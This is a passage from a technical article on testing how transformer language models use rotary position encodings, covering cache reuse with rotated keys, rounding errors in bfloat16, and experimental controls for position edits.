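In this example, the multiplier is 2.35. If the model now answers "France", it may be only because "Thailand" lost attention and "France" was the next candidate.

The same formula shows why moving an attention sink is risky. If the first token receives 0.9 of a head's attention and moving it reduces this to 0.5, the weight on every other token grows fivefold. In a model without a start token, "Alice" would be the first token of the prompt and could be a sink. Adding a few introductory words before the names would keep them out of the first position.

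### Stored text at new positions

The closest large-scale evidence on moved text comes from the cache-reuse systems mentioned earlier, which use position-independent caching. They process each passage once, by itself, and rotate its stored keys to new positions when the passage appears in another prompt.

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of *CacheWeave* on Qwen3-4B. Their tests included 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage.

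| How the model processed the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Together, as in an ordinary prompt | 80.0% |
| Separately, with keys rotated to their new positions | 2.5% |
| Separately, then 20% of tokens recomputed (ProphetKV) | 59.5% |
| Separately, then 20% of tokens recomputed (CacheBlend) | 64.5% |

Recomputed tokens can attend to everything before them, including earlier passages. The methods differ in how they choose these tokens. ProphetKV selects those that receive the most attention from the question. CacheBlend selects those whose keys and values differ most from the ones they would have in an ordinary prompt. According to *VLCache* (2025), CacheBlend makes this comparison in the first three layers and recomputes the selected tokens in the remaining ones. EPIC recomputes the first tokens of each passage. Pan and colleagues report that EPIC's accuracy is close to CacheBlend's or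 below it, though they ran the comparison themselves and were proposing a competing method.

After the rotation, every key is at the position it would have in an ordinary prompt, with no overlaps, gaps or negative offsets. The hidden states still differ from those in an ordinary prompt, because the model processed each passage without the ones before it. *RelaxKV* (2026) draws the same distinction between correcting a key's position and restoring its missing context. Recomputation changes only the states, and it recovers up to 62 of the 77.5 points lost in the fall from 80.0 to 2.5 per cent, so the fall does not show that models cannot cope with moved text.

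The first tokens of each passage seem to matter most. *DARIC* (2026) compared rotated keys and values with those from an ordinary prompt and found that recomputing the first tokens reduced the difference especially well. This is probably because a passage's first token could attend only to itself when the model processed the passage alone. In Qwen-2.5-3B, whatever token comes first becomes a sink, so a prompt assembled from ten passages could contain ten sinks. *DARIC* also found that the difference grew with the number of separate passages.

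Recomputation works better on some tasks than on others. In a test that asked for several values hidden in different passages, Qwen3-4B scored 88.6 on ordinary prompts but 26.6 when CacheBlend recomputed 20 per cent of the tokens.

#### Missing information or unfamiliar states

Losing context can hurt a model by removing information or by producing hidden states that the model has never learned to use. Pan and colleagues helped separate these effects by retraining Qwen3-4B to answer from separately processed passages, without recomputing any tokens. Accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose to 71.8 per cent, although the passages still could not attend to one another. Most of the information needed to answer must therefore have been available to the question tokens, but the original model failed to use it.

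They also trained two partial versions. Changing only how the model read the stored passages gave 13.5 per cent, while changing only how it processed them before storage gave 61.5 per cent. The original model's main problem was apparently the states it produced from isolated passages.

A model can also fail after a position intervention even when the information it needs is still there. Retraining can reveal this, but it changes the model, so it cannot show how the original model normally found the answer.

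### Moving positions without changing the states

*CacheWeave* changes the hidden states and gives the keys normal positions. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* keeps the stored states fixed and changes only their positions. In one experiment, Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 500 questions about long conversations. The researchers selected up to 8,192 tokens from each conversation and kept only their keys and values, which left gaps in the position numbers where the other tokens had been.

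| Positions of the stored keys | Positions of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with gaps | Original | 26.4% |
| Consecutive | Original | 8.4% |
| Consecutive | Directly after the keys | 36.2% |
| Original, with gaps | 2,048 later | 27.2% |
| All 2,048 later | 2,048 later | 27.2% |

Position alone can evidently have a large effect, but the second row does not show that the model normally finds facts by their position. In a conversation of 112,000 tokens, this edit puts even the last stored key more than 100,000 positions before the question. With nothing nearby to attend to, the model may stop working normally.

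The improvement in the third row is harder to explain as disruption, because a disrupted model should not answer more questions correctly. Accuracy also rose as the researchers closed more of the gaps. But closing gaps also shortens distances, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

An unfamiliar arrangement is not always harmful. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 200 questions, the researchers also gave the stored tokens consecutive positions in random order, so words from the same sentence could be thousands of positions apart. Averaged over three random orders, accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points higher than with the original gaps. Keeping the tokens in their original order added another 7.0 points. The random order probably did so little harm because the stored hidden states already contained information about the surrounding words.

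### Explanations and controls

The next table pairs each explanation for a result with a way to test it.

| Result | Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The hidden states or the causal mask supply position | Compare frozen with recomputed states, and edit the stored order of mention |
| No change | Another head or token compensates | Measure the edited head directly, and prevent later heads from responding |
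| No change | The move is too small | Vary the distance |
| No change | The code makes the wrong edit | Confirm that a known previous-token head follows the edit |
| Change | The edit disrupts attention in general | Move an irrelevant token equally far |
| Change | Rounding error | Shift every position equally |

If the answer stays the same and the controls rule out the other explanations, the model probably does not use apparent position for the task. If the answer changes and the controls show neither disruption nor rounding error, position is the more likely cause.

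### Shifting every position equally

Because an equal shift leaves every offset unchanged, any change in the model's output comes from rounding or from a mistake in the code.

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shifted all positions by 16, 64 or 256. In four RoPE models with 64-bit arithmetic, no attention score changed by more than $4.4 \times 10^{-12}$ times the largest score. In four models with added position vectors, the biggest change in the first layer ranged from 0.42 to 1.19 times the largest score. With 32-bit arithmetic, shifts of up to 256 positions reduced accuracy by as much as 52 percentage points in models with added vectors, but changed it by at most 0.03 points in RoPE models.

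The 16-bit format bfloat16 is less reliable. Software often calculates the rotation in 32-bit format, then rounds the rotated queries and keys to bfloat16 before taking their dot product. The rounding error depends on each rotated vector's direction, which depends on the token's absolute position.

For example, let the unrotated query and key both be $(1, 0)$, with a frequency of 0.5 radians per token. At positions 10 and 7, the rotated query and key round to $(0.2832, -0.9570)$ and $(-0.9375, -0.3516)$, and their dot product is 0.0710. At positions 26 and 23, they round to $(0.9063, 0.4199)$ and $(0.4824, -0.8750)$, and their dot product is 0.0698. Both pairs have an offset of 3, so the exact dot product is 0.0707 in both cases. If both vectors were eight times as long, the difference between the two rounded dot products would grow from 0.0012 to about 0.08.

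Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested whether shifting all positions changes the attention weights in LLaMA-2-7B, using 50 texts of 4,096 tokens. It did in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit format. Most of the change was in attention to the first token, and the error in that token's scores grew with the length of the text.

The errors may also affect training. Wang and colleagues adapted LLaMA-2-7B to 128,000-token inputs that contained several documents, and blocked attention between documents. Restarting the position numbers for each document should have made no difference, but it improved performance on long texts. The researchers suggest that bfloat16 makes RoPE depend partly on absolute position, but call for more research to confirm this. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* derives an upper limit on RoPE's base from the effect of precision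 on position encoding, which it describes as underexplored.

Shifting every position by the same amount shows how large an effect rounding alone can produce. In the experiment with long conversations, shifting everything by 2,048 positions raised accuracy from 26.4 to 27.2 per cent, a net gain of four correct answers out of 500. Shifting only the question by 2,048 positions also gave 27.2 per cent, so there is no reason to attribute the gain to the greater distance.

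Rounding errors differ from shift to shift, so testing several shifts is better than testing one. Repeating part of the experiment in 32-bit format also helps, because a change that then disappears was probably due to rounding. A change that remains suggests a coding mistake, such as shifting the keys but not the queries.

Some mistakes pass this test, however. If the code multiplies both the rotated query and the rotated key by the same wrong rotation $M$, their dot product is

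$$(Mq)^{\top}(Mk) = q^{\top}M^{\top}Mk = q^{\top}k$$

An equal shift therefore cannot detect a rotation that pairs the wrong coordinates or turns them in the wrong direction.

### Checking the edit on a previous-token head

A previous-token head can reveal such mistakes because its normal behaviour is easy to predict. In the prompt about Alice and Bob, "Thailand" is at position 8, the full stop is at position 9, and "Where", the first word of the question, is at position 10. If the experimenter swaps the positions of the full stop and "Thailand", the head should shift its attention from the full stop to "Thailand".

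The experimenter should first check that the head attends to the preceding token in the texts used for the experiment. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. Across 150 examples from a large text collection, it attended most to the preceding token only 42 per cent of the time. If such a head failed to follow an edit, the experimenter could not tell whether the code or the label was wrong. For experiments on Gemma 7B, head 8 in the first layer, described earlier, would be a safer choice.

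This control mainly tests the fast pairs, because previous-token heads rely on them. It could miss an error in the slow pairs, so it does not replace a direct comparison of the edited key with one that the library rotates to the same position.

### Moving an irrelevant token

The experimenter can test for general disruption by moving a token that should not affect the answer. If moving "lives" by five positions changes the answer as often as moving "Thailand" does, the effect is not specific to the country's position.

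The comparison is fair only if the two moves disturb attention by similar amounts. "Thailand" may receive much more attention than "lives" before the move, and so have more to lose. An irrelevant token can also gain attention when it moves. If its weight rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the weights of all the other tokens fall by about half. Recording the weights before and after each move shows whether the disturbances are similar.

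Moving the same token to two different positions gives a more closely matched control. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model finds a person's country three positions after the name. Moving "Thailand" from position 8 to position 3 puts it three positions after "Alice", so the model should become more likely to answer "Thailand" when asked about her. Moving it from 8 to 13 covers the same distance but should not have this effect. The prompt would need filler before the question to make room for this second move. If both moves make "Thailand" equally more likely, the hypothesis does not explain the result.

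The total probability of the two countries is another check. If the edit makes the model switch from one country to the other, the total should stay high. If the probability of both falls and unrelated words become likely, the edit has probably disrupted the model.

### Varying the distance

A pair with frequency $\theta$ turns by one radian every $1/\theta$ tokens. With LLaMA's 64 pairs and base of 10,000, this takes about 2 tokens for pair 5, 100 for pair 32 and 1,000 for pair 48. Feng and Steinhardt's nine-token swap turned pair 32 by only 0.09 radians.

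Longer moves rotate more pairs far enough to test them, but they can take the model outside its training range. In the original LLaMA, no move within the 2,048-token limit can rotate pairs 53 to 63 by a full radian. A null result for those pairs may therefore mean only that their rotation has little effect in texts of normal length.

The original distances also matter. The long-conversation experiment moved the question by 2,048 positions, but some of the stored text was already tens of thousands of positions away. The same move in a short prompt would change every offset by a much larger proportion.

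Testing a series of distances is more informative than making a single large move. A fixed-offset head should respond at particular distances, and a head that uses one fast-rotating pair of dimensions should respond periodically. If the model's answer changes abruptly at the edge of the training range and stays wrong beyond it, disruption from unfamiliar positions is a more likely explanation.

### Detecting compensation

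A position edit can change what one head does without changing the model's answer, because other heads can compensate. Suppose a head adds 2 to the difference between the logits for "Thailand" and "France", and the edit removes this contribution. If other heads make up 70 per cent of the loss, the difference falls by only 0.6. The 70 per cent figure comes from the study of disabled heads that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, and compensation after a position edit could be larger or smaller.

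The experimenter can look for compensation by first measuring the edited head's attention and output. If neither changes, there is nothing to compensate for. If they change but the answer does not, the experimenter then repeats the edit while holding the outputs of all later heads at their original values. In the example, the logit difference would then fall by the full 2. If it still does not fall, the head's contribution probably does not matter for this answer.

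Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot respond to one another's outputs, but they can independently provide the same information. Other tokens can too. For example, the comma or full stop after a country's name may contain a copy of that name. Testing for this redundancy requires editing the heads together or moving the country and the punctuation as a unit.

### Comparing frozen with recomputed states

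Running the same edit with frozen and with recomputed states helps to locate where position matters.

| Frozen states | Recomputed states | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The answer does not depend on the edited rotation at this distance, or something compensates |
| No change | Change | The model uses the rotation when it processes the context, or the edit disrupts that processing |
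| Change | No change | The question's reading of the context depends on the rotation, but the recomputed states compensate |
| Change | Change | The question's reading depends on the rotation, and the processing of the context may too |

Recomputing the model's states can itself disrupt the model, because it lets context tokens attend to keys at negative offsets. The control should therefore move an irrelevant token both with and without recomputation. If moving that token changes the answer only with recomputation, a similar change from moving "Thailand" is weak evidence that the model uses the country's position.

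Recomputing a few tokens can be worse than recomputing none. Pan and colleagues tested this on three models they had trained to use separately processed passages. When ProphetKV recomputed 5 per cent of the tokens, average accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell by 2.9 percentage points, even though those tokens now had access to more context. This is possibly because the models had never learned to handle a mixture of recomputed and original states. An experimenter who freezes some context tokens and recomputes others creates a similar mixture, and should check that it doesn't change the answer when no position has moved.
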